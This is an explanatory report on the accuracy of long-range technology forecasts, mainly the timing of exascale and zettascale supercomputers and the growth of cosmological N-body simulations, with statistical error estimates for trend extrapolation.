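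In their data the ratio is about 0.5 for transistors and 0.8 for memory chips. With those values, 20 yearly changes and a ten-year wait, their full formula gives a standard deviation of 2.5 years for transistors and 4.4 years for memory chips. If the growth of record runs is about as noisy, a careful ten-year forecast will typically be wrong by 2.5 to 4.4 years, and about one forecast in three will miss by more.

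### How published forecasts have done

Hindcasts show how a mechanical rule would have performed. The track record of published forecasts is separate evidence, because forecasters also choose what to forecast and many of them rely on judgement instead of a fitted trend.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is encouraging for trend extrapolation, which is a quantitative method for predicting timing.

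Their results by forecast horizon are less encouraging. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 per cent of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and only 14 per cent for longer ones.

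Accumulated random shocks do not explain that drop. If a random walk is as noisy as the records for transistors and memory chips, and forecasts are based on 20 years of data, between half and three quarters of ten-year forecasts should pass the 30 per cent test. For 20-year forecasts the share should rise to between 60 and 85 per cent, because the allowed error doubles while the expected error less than doubles. The drop more likely occurred because many long-range forecasts were about things that never happened. It is much safer to forecast the next doubling of an established trend than a technology nobody has yet built.

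The same company later did a larger study of 423 forecasts made for ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. This time, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were about as accurate as those for ten.

That result should not carry much weight. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned against drawing major conclusions from the study, which it had commissioned. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts on other kinds of forecast. The researchers could also verify only 57 per cent of the forecasts they considered suitable for checking.

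Kott and Perconti themselves were much more optimistic about long-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior scientists and technologists working for the US Army judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. But a forecast counted as correct if the technology existed anywhere by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early. This test is easier than the one Fye and colleagues used, and it barely measures errors in dates. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

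Forecasts about computing were unusually accurate in several of these studies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge the list. They rated fewer than half of all the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication. Albright suggested that steady trends in the capability and cost of computers were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. Fye and colleagues also found computing forecasts more accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

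Even so, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the opinions that rated these innovations very likely. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that this most naturally means they expected about 90 to 95 per cent of the innovations to occur, but only about 45 per cent did.

Forecasts don't clearly tend to be too early or too late, despite what stories about failed predictions suggest. Fye and colleagues found the two errors equally common, as did Mullins. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had a small slow bias, and only at long horizons. These results don't support adding a standard delay to every extrapolated date, though forecasters in a particular field may still tend to be early.

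Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from this literature. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a high success rate may just mean that the forecasts were easy.

Forecasts of when record runs will happen avoid some of these problems. Anyone can check when a machine first passed 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK, and a simple extrapolation provides a baseline that other forecasts lack. But these forecasts often don't include probabilities either. Suto named a month without a range, and Springel and colleagues wrote only "around 2035".

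### Where the error estimates may be too small

The best evidence on the size of the errors concerns unit costs. A record run depends on these, but also on how much someone is willing to spend and how much of a machine they can use. In a first look at production, Farmer and Lafond found that it was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Total spending may well behave more like production than like unit cost. Records also rise in steps, which a random walk with even, symmetrical shocks does not reproduce.

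The choice of technologies may also make the errors look smaller. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. The remaining 53 were therefore selected partly because their trends lasted. A forecaster in the middle of that period could not have known which costs would keep falling, and would have made some forecasts for technologies that were about to stop improving.

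There is hardly any evidence about the size of errors for distant dates. The longest record is for the price of milk, at 79 years, and the next longest is 40 years. Milk supplies about a fifth of the forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. Giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results much, which is reassuring for those horizons. Farmer and Lafond again found little change when they extended the test to 73 years, but every forecast for more than 34 years ahead was for the price of milk.

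The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. Some trends in Farmer and Lafond's data did bend, and the errors they measured include those cases, so θ = 0.63 may already allow for bends of ordinary size and frequency. But it cannot allow for a lasting change in the particular trend being forecast. In the invented example, if the growth rate halved tomorrow and stayed there, the expected wait would rise from 10 years to 20, which is beyond even the widest range in the table. The late arrival of exascale computers raises the same difficulty, because a range calculated from past noise will be too narrow if growth has slowed.

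## Did the dates set for faster supercomputers hold?

In the late 2000s, many supercomputer planners were aiming for a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s by 2018. Frontier was the first to publicly demonstrate that speed, in June 2022. The delay is unusually easy to measure because supercomputer owners have run the same test for more than 30 years and the results come out regularly.

### The test and the list

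Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, devised the LINPACK benchmark in 1979, and the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on a later version of it. The machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The standard method takes about two thirds of n³ operations when n is large, and the machine's speed is that number divided by the running time. The calculation must use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits.

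Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500 list, said in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon* that in 2013 a benchmark run occupied a petascale machine for 25 to 30 hours.

According to TOP500, the list began in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. Its compilers made a second list later that year, found comparing the two revealing, and have published a new edition every June and November since. Anyone can therefore date a milestone to within six months if the machine's owner submits a result.

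In June 1997, ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first machine on the list to exceed 10^12 FLOP/s. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed 10^15 in June 2008, and Frontier passed 10^18 in June 2022. The first of these thousandfold steps took 11 years. Assuming the same interval for the second would have put the first exascale machine in June 2019, three years too early.

### Where 2018 came from

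Earlier history encouraged people to expect an even shorter wait. *Exascale Computing* (Borkar, 2013), a talk by an Intel engineer, included a chart that marked successive thousandfold steps as 12, 11 and 10 years. The first two match the time from the Cray-2, which reached a gigaFLOP/s in 1985, to ASCI Red, and from ASCI Red to Roadrunner. Adding 10 years to Roadrunner's date puts the next step in 2018.

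The 2018 date for exascale computers was also a target. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* reports on a December 2009 workshop whose stated purpose was to identify the obstacles to building them by then. Participants started from that date and compared chip makers' plans with what such a machine would need.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had considered an even earlier date, 2015. In 2007 it asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame to assemble a panel of experts and find out whether a thousandfold increase was possible by then. The panel's 2008 report estimated how much electricity such a machine would use instead of extrapolating a trend. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) explains the reasoning.

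DARPA wanted an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 FLOP/s, to use no more than 20 megawatts. That allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At the time of the study, the arithmetic circuits alone used about 70. The panel expected that figure to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade, but this would hardly help, because moving numbers in and out of memory takes far more energy than adding them. With a conventional design, the panel expected at best 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation by 2015, so the machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

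The panel then sketched a new design, with 742 simple processor cores on each chip and memory attached directly to the chip. The machine would have filled 583 racks and used 67 megawatts. Kogge thought even this was optimistic, because it assumed that most data would come from nearby memory, and he cited a later estimate of about 500 megawatts. He concluded that the machine DARPA wanted was out of reach by 2015 and might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

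The panel was right about 2015 but much too pessimistic about the years that followed. Frontier used 21.1 megawatts to run LINPACK at just over 1.1 exaFLOP/s, according to The Next Platform (2022), or about 19 picojoules per operation. LINPACK moves unusually little data for each operation, so the comparison slightly favors Frontier. Frontier also needed no radical redesign. Al Geist, a chief technologist at Oak Ridge, told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that the exotic technology of the 2008 report had proved unnecessary and that the path to exascale was a series of "very incremental steps". One step was using graphics processors, which Oak Ridge had adopted for its Titan machine in 2012, when they were best known for computer games.

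### The later forecasts were better

By 2013 some leading experts no longer expected an exascale machine by 2018. In January Dongarra and Simon discussed the problem of power in an interview, and The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* (2013) summed up the interview as meaning no exascale for at least eight years. In May Simon gave talks on why exascale would not arrive by 2020. He had also bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 that no machine would exceed 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK by November 2019.

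Simon objected to trend extrapolation itself. He said a 1992 forecast of the first teraFLOP/s machine had a good chance of being right, but extending the same line for another 10 or 12 years was "wrong" because computing was about to undergo a disruptive change in technology. Clock speeds had stopped rising around 2004, and the most efficient machines needed one or two megawatts per petaFLOP/s. He thought the recent improvement in efficiency was a one-time gain from the switch to graphics processors and other simple cores. He also blamed Congress for not providing enough money.

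He was right about the date. In November 2019 the fastest machine on the list was still Summit, with a peak of about 200 petaFLOP/s. But he underestimated how efficient later machines would be. Frontier used graphics processors to reach about 0.019 megawatts per petaFLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times better than his figure.

Dongarra made the most accurate forecast, telling VR World (2015) that the United States would reach exascale in 2022. He expected the technology to be ready around 2020 and the funding to follow two years later. Building an exascale machine with the technology of the time would have taken about 30 copies of Tianhe-2, the Chinese computer then ranked fastest, and both the price and the power consumption would have been prohibitive.

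Dongarra's date is weak evidence that experts beat trend lines, because he had a shorter horizon than the people who chose 2018 and was close to the project that would build the machine. He based his date partly on knowledge of how the government would buy it. Even so, he treated the budget as a separate thing to forecast, which can't be done by extrapolating machine speeds.

In *Preparing for Post-Exascale Computing*, written when Frontier was new, Oak Ridge computer scientist Jeffrey Vetter (2022) looked back on the whole set of predictions. He counts power as a success, because it came in at around 20 megawatts when people had feared a gigawatt. He also counts it as a success that few major programs had needed rewriting. The misses he lists include the date, which was four years later than the expected 2018, and the growing number of immature programming systems. He says the forecasters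 overlooked AI entirely, as well as the total cost of the American effort, which was approaching $3.6 billion including software, engineering contracts and the machines themselves.

Dates also slipped for machines that were already on order. In 2022 The Next Platform reported that El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would be fully operational in 2023, but it did not take first place on the TOP500 list until November 2024. According to an earlier article in The Next Platform, the European Union's supercomputing body had spoken of three exascale machines by 2022 or 2023. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that Europe's first, JUPITER, reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s in November 2025. It was still Europe's only exascale machine in June 2026.

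### Was 2022 within the expected error?

A hindcast from 2008 shows whether a miss of two or three years should have been surprising. Kogge gives the theoretical peak speed of the machine at the top of the list each November, omitting years in which the leader did not change. The leader's peak speed rose from 236 gigaFLOP/s in 1993 to 1.457 petaFLOP/s in 2008. Filling each gap with the previous year's value gives 15 yearly changes, with a mean of 0.253 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 0.238.

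From 1.457 petaFLOP/s to one exaFLOP/s is 2.84 orders of magnitude, so the expected wait was

2.84 / 0.253 = 11.2 years

which gives a date of early 2020. The random-walk formula, with future shocks and the uncertain drift both included, gives an error in size of

0.238 × √(11.2 + 11.2²/15) ≈ 1.05 orders of magnitude

Dividing this by the yearly growth gives 4.2 years. Frontier was the first machine on the list to pass 10^18 FLOP/s, both in peak speed and on LINPACK. It came about 2.3 years after the central date, or just over half a standard deviation, which is well within the interval.

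This test is easy to pass, since any date from the end of 2015 to the spring of 2024 would have been within one standard deviation. The interval is wide because the fastest supercomputer's speed rises in jumps. It didn't change in six of the 15 years, and the noise is 0.94 times the average growth, compared with about 0.5 for the cost of transistors. Farmer and Lafond's correction for shocks that carry over would widen the standard deviation to 5.7 years, but it doesn't suit these data. The correction assumes that good years tend to follow each other, whereas a jump in this record tends to be followed by a year with no change.

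A forecast of early 2020 with this range would have been right. The published forecasts gave 2018 without such a range, and 2018 was earlier than the list's average growth implied.

### When growth slowed

The interval also hides a real change in the trend. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* (November 2019) dates the slowdown across the whole list to 2008 and attributes it to the end of an era in which chips could run faster without using more power. The top speed kept growing at its earlier pace for longer. It rose 33-fold in five years, from Roadrunner's LINPACK speed of 1.026 petaFLOP/s to the 33.9 petaFLOP/s at which Tianhe-2 entered the list in June 2013. It then took nine years to grow by almost the same factor again, to Frontier's speed.

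Tianhe-2 appeared a month after Simon's interview. A forecaster who extended the line from Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 would have expected an exascale machine in the spring of 2018, which seemed to confirm the popular date. But growth in record speeds was about to slow, and Simon's technical objections were a better guide than the newest data point.

The Next Platform (2015) reported that growth in the TOP500 list's total performance had been at an all-time low for two years, though it expected new machines at national laboratories to speed up growth again. TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve". The combined speed of all 500 machines had risen only from 2.22 to 2.43 exaFLOP/s in six months. Tom's Hardware reported a total of 19.57 exaFLOP/s for November 2026. That works out to a doubling about every two years since 2020.

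*The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* also predicted that exascale machines would bring a burst of new entries, limited to the first wave or two, after which turnover would fall again. That forecast has held up well. The November 2026 list had the same ten leaders as the June list and, according to TOP500 (2026), a record low number of new systems. But the article expected turnover to fall because chips would stop improving, and the more immediate cause in 2026 was that AI companies were buying so much of the hardware.

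### Dates for 10^21 FLOP/s

The next thousandfold step, to 10^21 FLOP/s, is called zettascale. LineShine, the leader in November 2026, would have to be 455 times faster to reach it on LINPACK, a gap of 2.66 orders of magnitude. The forecast date for closing that gap depends heavily on which years go into the fit. The table shows growth from the record at the start of each period to the record at its end.

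| Growth measured over | Orders of magnitude a year | Starting point | Year of 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 to June 2008 | 0.27 | Roadrunner in 2008 | 2030 |
| June 1997 to June 2008 | 0.27 | LineShine in November 2026 | 2036 |
| June 2008 to November 2026 | 0.18 | LineShine in November 2026 | 2041 |
| June 2013 to November 2026 | 0.14 | LineShine in November 2026 | 2046 |

A forecaster in 2008 would have predicted zettascale in 2030, while one who measures growth from Tianhe-2 onwards would now predict 2046. If the record is as noisy relative to its growth as it was before 2008, a 15-year wait has a standard deviation of about five years, so the last three rows don't really contradict one another. The first row looks too early. The record has only doubled in the almost four and a half years since Frontier's debut. Extending that rate would put zettascale in the 2060s, but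 two machines are too few to give a reliable rate.

The published dates are earlier than most of these. A Chinese team has forecast zettascale by 2035. The record would have to grow by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year from now on to reach it by the end of that year. That is slightly faster than it grew between ASCI Red and Roadrunner, and over 60 per cent faster than it has grown since. In 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said the company was aiming for zettascale by 2027. If he meant speed on LINPACK, a machine hundreds of times faster than any on the latest list would have to appear within about a year.

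A power calculation like Kogge's also makes the 2035 date look difficult to meet. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list, a small one in Toulouse, reaches 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, a zettascale machine would use nearly 14 gigawatts. LineShine has almost exactly the same efficiency as Frontier had in 2022, about 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so recent growth in the record has come from using more electricity.

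Kogge's own example is a reason not to treat such a calculation as proof. He calculated that scaling up Blue Waters, a machine then under construction in Illinois, to exascale would take 1.5 gigawatts, and called the idea absurd. Eleven years later, Frontier needed almost 80 times less power per operation than the scaled-up Blue Waters would have. A similar improvement would reduce the power needed for a zettascale machine to about 175 megawatts, but nothing since 2022 suggests that such an improvement is under way.

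Buyers may also lose interest before engineers solve the problem. In a 2022 presentation reported by The Next Platform, analysts at the market research firm Hyperion Research expected the price of an exascale machine to fall from about $600 million to $350 million. They thought customers would increasingly choose several smaller, more specialised systems over one large one. If so, the chips for a faster record machine could exist for years before anyone builds it.

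### What the record leaves out

These dates cover only machines whose owners chose to report them. China stopped submitting its largest computers for several years. Bob Sorensen of Hyperion believed this was a political decision to avoid more friction with the United States over technology. He had unofficial information that one Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, had been running since March 2021 and might have reached exascale, with a second perhaps following late that year. If OceanLight did reach exascale in March 2021, it did so 15 months before Frontier's result, and the simple forecast of June 2019 was less than two years early.

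Like Chinese organisations, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuses to take part in the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The list has also included machines that do little science. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* complained that Chinese internet companies and their suppliers had run LINPACK on many sections of their huge clusters just to show off their speed. Both practices make the list's total a poor measure of scientific computing, though padding the list with small machines doesn't affect the record.

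The largest omission is now commercial AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two biggest AI data centres, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of about 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI training. The larger site has at least half of the combined computing power, so its peak must be at least about 10^21 FLOP/s.

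By that loose standard zettascale has already arrived, well ahead of every date in the table. But the standard counts theoretical peak speed, using numbers a quarter as long as LINPACK's, and the chips at a site don't necessarily work together as one machine. Exascale, the previous milestone, was ambiguous in the same way. In 2021 The Next Platform noted that many computing centres were already claiming exascale based on lower-precision peaks, and it refused to count them. If a forecast for 10^21 FLOP/s doesn't specify the precision and the test, it could be judged either right or wrong by 20 years from the same facts.

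For many scientific programs, even the LINPACK record overstates progress. LineShine is five times as fast on LINPACK as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list in 2020, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, a more memory-intensive test. LineShine ranks first on HPCG with 22.0 petaFLOP/s, only a hundredth of its LINPACK speed, and Fugaku still ranks third with 16.0. Extending the LINPACK trend would give dates that are much too early for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

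## Did the largest simulations of the universe keep to their trend?

Until 2012, the largest simulations of the universe kept pace with a very optimistic extrapolation of their growth, but they then fell behind it. The record number of particles has not risen since 2020, although today's fastest supercomputer is five times as fast as the fastest one in 2020.

Most of these records are N-body simulations. The program fills a box with point masses, called particles, spread almost evenly but with slight variations in density like those soon after the Big Bang. It calculates the pull of gravity on every particle, moves them all a little, and repeats this thousands of times until it reaches the present day. Each particle represents a lump of matter rather than a star or any other real object. In the Millennium Simulation, which Volker Springel and his colleagues finished in 2004, each one represented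 dark matter with the mass of about 1.2 billion suns. With more particles, a team can simulate a larger region, or the same region in finer detail.

The simplest program would calculate the force between every pair of particles. For the Millennium Simulation's 10^10 particles, that means 5 × 10^19 pairs at each step, a hundred times the number of floating-point operations the entire simulation actually used. Real programs take shortcuts, such as treating a distant group of particles as a single mass. *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) attributes the exponential growth in particle numbers to a new type of computer every decade and to better methods, which gradually made the work grow in proportion to the number of particles rather than its square.

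### The forecast for 2035

In the supplement to their paper, Springel and colleagues wrote that if the progress since the 1970s continued for another three decades, "we may expect cosmological simulations with ~10^20 particles some time around 2035". That would be enough particles to represent each star individually in a region as large as the one they simulated. They made the forecast in passing and did not show how they arrived at it.

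The forecast of 10^20 particles in 2035 doesn't follow from the forecasters' own doubling time of 16.5 months, which leads to that number only around 2050. Starting from 10^10 particles in 2004, the 22.5 doublings possible by 2035 would give about 6 × 10^16, or 1,600 times fewer than forecast.

The published forecast now looks out of reach. The largest finished run has 4.4 trillion particles, so the record would have to double every four and a half months to reach 10^20 particles by the end of 2035, which is faster than the training compute of leading AI models has grown. The trend implied by the 16.5-month doubling time is a fairer test of the method.

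### The later records

South Korean cosmologists made several of the next large runs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2011), in *The New Horizon Run Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, reported two runs with 216 and 374 billion particles, after an earlier run with 70 billion. A French run, described in *DEUS Full Observable ΛCDM Universe Simulation*, followed with 550 billion. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *CUBE*, described Cosmo-π, which had 4.4 trillion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing Abell 2744 with the HyperMillennium Simulation*, described a run with 4.2 trillion.

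The table compares these runs with two forecasts. Suto's line is the one he fitted in 2003. The Millennium line starts from the Millennium Simulation in 2004 and doubles every 16.5 months.

| Simulation and machine | Year | Particles | Suto's line | Millennium line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium (IBM p690, Germany) | 2004 | 10 billion | 0.7 billion | 10 billion |
| Horizon Run 1 (Tachyon, South Korea) | 2009 | 70 billion | 8 billion | 125 billion |
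| Horizon Run 3 | 2011 | 374 billion | 22 billion | 340 billion |
| DEUS (Curie, France) | 2012 | 550 billion | 36 billion | 570 billion |
| Cosmo-π (π 2.0, China) | 2020 | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Frontier-E (Frontier, United States) | 2024 | 4.0 trillion, half of them gas | 14 trillion | 240 trillion |
| HyperMillennium (ORISE, China) | 2026 | 4.2 trillion | 37 trillion | 660 trillion |

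HyperMillennium is dated by its public release. Using the year of the 2025 paper instead would lower Suto's figure to 22 trillion, still five times too high.

When the HyperMillennium team released its data in April 2026, China Daily's *Scientists create largest-ever cosmological simulation as new window into universe* (2026) repeated the claim that the simulation was the largest ever, but Cosmo-π had about 5 per cent more particles. On the same day Li (2026), in *From Big Bang to present*, more carefully called HyperMillennium "one of the largest". The Euclid Flagship simulation, which astronomers made for the European space telescope Euclid, has 4.1 trillion particles. So four teams have built simulations within about 10 per cent of each other in size.

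Cosmo-π's own claim to the record depends on which programs count. Cheng and colleagues calculated gravity with a grid that had one cell for each particle, and each cell was 65 times as wide as the finest detail in HyperMillennium's gravity. Their program can add direct forces between close neighbours, but a run that relied on the grid alone would not qualify for Suto's series or for Springel's. Leaving it out would make little difference. An earlier run called TianNu, on the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, had 2.97 trillion particles and was also above Suto's line for 2020. (TianNu has its own complication, because eight out of nine of its particles represented neutrinos, a very light kind of particle, and only the ninth represented dark matter.)

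### Which line was right?

The two lines are almost parallel, so they differ nearly entirely in where they start. The Millennium Simulation had 15 times as many particles as Suto's line gives for 2004.

That lead lasted for eight years. In 2012 DEUS was still 15 times above Suto's line and within 4 per cent of the Millennium line. Anyone scoring the forecasts that year would have concluded that starting from the latest record was right. Growth even seemed to be speeding up, since a chart in the *DEUS* paper showed recent simulations growing faster than a doubling every 18 months.

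Growth then slowed. The record rose 55-fold between 2004 and 2012 but only eightfold in the next eight years, and it has not risen since. By 2026 it was about 1/150 of the value on the Millennium line and one-eighth of the value on Suto's.

The particle counts also exaggerate how well the early runs kept up with the trend. Horizon Run 1 had seven times as many particles as the Millennium Simulation, but it took 400 time steps instead of more than 11,000, and its gravitational resolution was 32 times coarser. To cover the whole observable universe, DEUS used particles about 1,400 times as heavy as the Millennium Simulation's. These choices were sensible for studying the largest structures, and they also reduced the computation needed for each particle.

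Suto's line did surprisingly well for a half-serious calculation. It put the first trillion-particle simulation in 2018, and Frontiere and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on a program for simulations of more than a trillion particles. The line reaches Cosmo-π's size in late 2021, about a year after the actual run. Some of this accuracy is luck, because these dates fall near the point where the record crossed the line, which was 15 times too low in 2012 and eight times too high in 2026.

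Random variation could explain why Suto's line is too high by 0.9 orders of magnitude in 2026. If particle records are as noisy relative to their growth as transistor costs, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude for a 23-year forecast based on 28 years of data. The Millennium line is too high by 2.2 orders of magnitude, over three times its expected error, mainly because it extends an exceptional lead indefinitely.

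People can still overlook the slowdown. *Numerical Cosmology*, from 2025, describes a "clear exponential growth" in which the number of particles doubles every year. Growth at that rate from the Millennium Simulation onward would have led to about 660 trillion particles by 2020.

### Why the count levelled off

Slower growth in supercomputer speed explains part of the change. The fastest machine's speed began to rise more slowly after 2013, at about the same time as the particle count did. But this slowdown doesn't explain why the particle count hasn't risen since 2020.

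Researchers who run these simulations most often give memory as the reason. A program has to store three coordinates and three velocities for each particle, which takes 24 bytes in single precision, and it needs more memory to calculate forces. The Millennium Simulation used almost all of its machine's one terabyte. TianNu used all the memory that Tianhe-2's main processors could reach but only about 30 per cent of the machine's computing power, because the rest was in coprocessors with little memory of their own.

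Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with HyperMillennium. To fit 4.2 trillion particles into memory, they calculated gravity with 32-bit numbers, but in tests this left too few small clumps of dark matter. They fixed this by storing positions as integers, which use the same space more efficiently. They also had to give up a more accurate way of setting the starting positions and postpone some of the analysis until after the run.

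But memory can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues cut memory use to 12.8 bytes per particle, compared with 186 for TianNu, by storing each particle's position and velocity relative to its surroundings. This let them set the record on a university machine with a peak of 2 petaFLOP/s, a hundredth of the speed of Summit, then the fastest on the TOP500 list. The part of Frontier that ran Frontier-E has about 4.6 petabytes of ordinary memory. At 12.8 bytes each, it could hold about 360 trillion particles, more than the Millennium line gives for 2024. Nobody has shown that the program would work at that size, and it calculates gravity coarsely. Still, a team whose only aim was to break the record could probably have gone well beyond 4.4 trillion particles.

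The results also take up a lot of space. The Millennium Simulation saved 64 snapshots of its particles, totaling nearly 20 terabytes. HyperMillennium saved 100 snapshots, totaling about 12,000 terabytes, 600 times as much. If a simulation on the Millennium line for 2026 saved its particles in the same way, it would need almost two million terabytes. A single snapshot of 10^20 particles would need about 240,000 times as much space as all of HyperMillennium's snapshots.

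Teams can store less data by analysing it during the run and discarding most of it. The *DEUS* team generated about 50 petabytes and kept one per cent. Frontier-E wrote over 100 petabytes, mostly backup copies, because machines as large as the one it ran on are typically interrupted every few hours. Writing all of this took only 2.6 per cent of the running time. Data volume makes a larger run more expensive and less convenient, but it doesn't limit simulations to about four trillion particles.

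The better explanation is that four trillion particles is close to what cosmologists currently need. New telescopes are mapping galaxies across much of the sky, and simulators want a box large enough to match the maps and particles light enough to show where faint galaxies form. Wang and colleagues put the requirement at a box about 10 billion light years on each side, with particles that each have the mass of about 150 million suns. Filling that box would take roughly seven trillion particles. HyperMillennium has a slightly larger box and particles three times as heavy. The Millennium line gives 660 trillion particles for 2026, nearly a hundred times the seven trillion required.

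Once a single run is large enough, it can be more useful to make many runs with different assumptions, as the AbacusSummit project did in 2021. Technology Networks' *Universe Simulation Involves Nearly 60 Trillion Particles* reports that the project spread nearly 60 trillion particles over more than 160 simulations. Lehman Garrison, one of its leaders, told the Simons Foundation's *Astrophysicists Reveal Largest-Ever Suite of Universe Simulations* (2021) that this was probably more particles than in all previous N-body simulations combined, though he said it was hard to be certain. The total is close to the Millennium line's 53 trillion for that year, which suggests that the computing power for simulations to keep growing was available. It doesn't count as a success for the forecast, because the forecast was about single runs.

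Comparing two runs can also answer a question that one larger run could not. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Illuminating the Physics of Dark Energy with the Discovery Simulations* describes two simulations with identical starting conditions. Dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant in one and changes over time in the other. Each simulation took days on the exascale machine Aurora, instead of the weeks earlier machines needed.

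### From more particles to more physics

Cosmologists have also used faster machines to add gas to their simulations. Dark matter responds only to gravity, which makes it relatively easy to simulate. Gas is harder because it has pressure, heats and cools, and collapses into stars. Some of these stars explode, and black holes at the centres of galaxies blow gas back out. Telescopes detect the stars and the gas, and Frontiere and colleagues say modern surveys are increasingly sensitive to these effects.

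Adding gas to a simulation takes much more computation and at least doubles the memory. To calculate the forces on one gas particle, the Frontier-E team's program has to use data from about 270 neighbours, and the gas can need thousands of small time steps where gravity alone would need far fewer. When the team compared Frontier-E with gravity-only simulations, they therefore counted each gas particle and dark matter particle pair as one element, which gives it two trillion elements instead of four trillion particles.

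Simulating gas as well as gravity leaves machine time for fewer particles. Frontier-E, which included gas, took 16 times as long as its gravity-only counterpart with two trillion particles. If the work grows in proportion to the number of particles, and if memory had allowed it, the same machine time could have run a gravity-only simulation of about 32 trillion particles, more than twice the number Suto's line gives for 2024.

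Suto had expected this change much too early. He recalls that around 1987 he doubted that simulations of gravity alone would get much further without gas and star formation, so he moved to other research. Gravity-only simulations then had a very productive decade, and he went back to them in the late 1990s, admitting that his decision had been premature. He could not have predicted either the change or its timing by fitting a line to particle counts.

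The total arithmetic used in the largest simulations kept growing. The Millennium Simulation took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP and Frontier-E about 3 × 10^23, or 600,000 times as many. Over 20 years that is a doubling about every 12.5 months, faster than the 16.5-month doubling that Springel and colleagues found for the number of particles. The number of particles rose only 400-fold in that time.

The amount of arithmetic is also an imperfect measure of progress, because some of the increase comes from a change in programming method. The Millennium program avoided unnecessary calculations by sorting its particles into smaller and smaller groups, down to single particles. The Frontier-E program stops at groups of a few hundred and calculates the forces between all the particles in neighbouring groups. This takes more arithmetic but suits graphics processors, which do arithmetic very efficiently. Progress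 has therefore probably been slower than the growth in FLOP, though much faster than the growth in particle count, which has been close to zero since 2020.

The record particle count may soon rise again. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AbacusAurora* describes a project to produce a simulation with 35 trillion particles, along with 200 smaller ones. If the team finished the largest simulation in 2026, it would be almost exactly on Suto's line. It would also change forecasts based on recent growth. At the average growth rate from DEUS in 2012 to the standing record in 2026, simulations would reach 10^20 particles around 2140. With AbacusAurora as the 2026 record, the same calculation gives 2076.

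## What became of the dates set for simulating aircraft and living cells?

Engineers simulated the turbulent air around a whole aircraft earlier than several forecasters had predicted, because they needed far fewer grid points than the forecasters had assumed. The number of atoms in the largest atom-by-atom simulations of biological molecules has grown about as fast as a 2014 forecast implied, but the length of time researchers can simulate has fallen well behind that forecast.

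### Three ways to simulate turbulent air

Air flowing over a wing breaks up into swirls called eddies. The largest can be metres wide and the smallest a fraction of a millimetre. A simulation can't reproduce an eddy smaller than one of its grid cells. Engineers therefore calculate some of the eddies and approximate the effect of the rest with a formula called a turbulence model.

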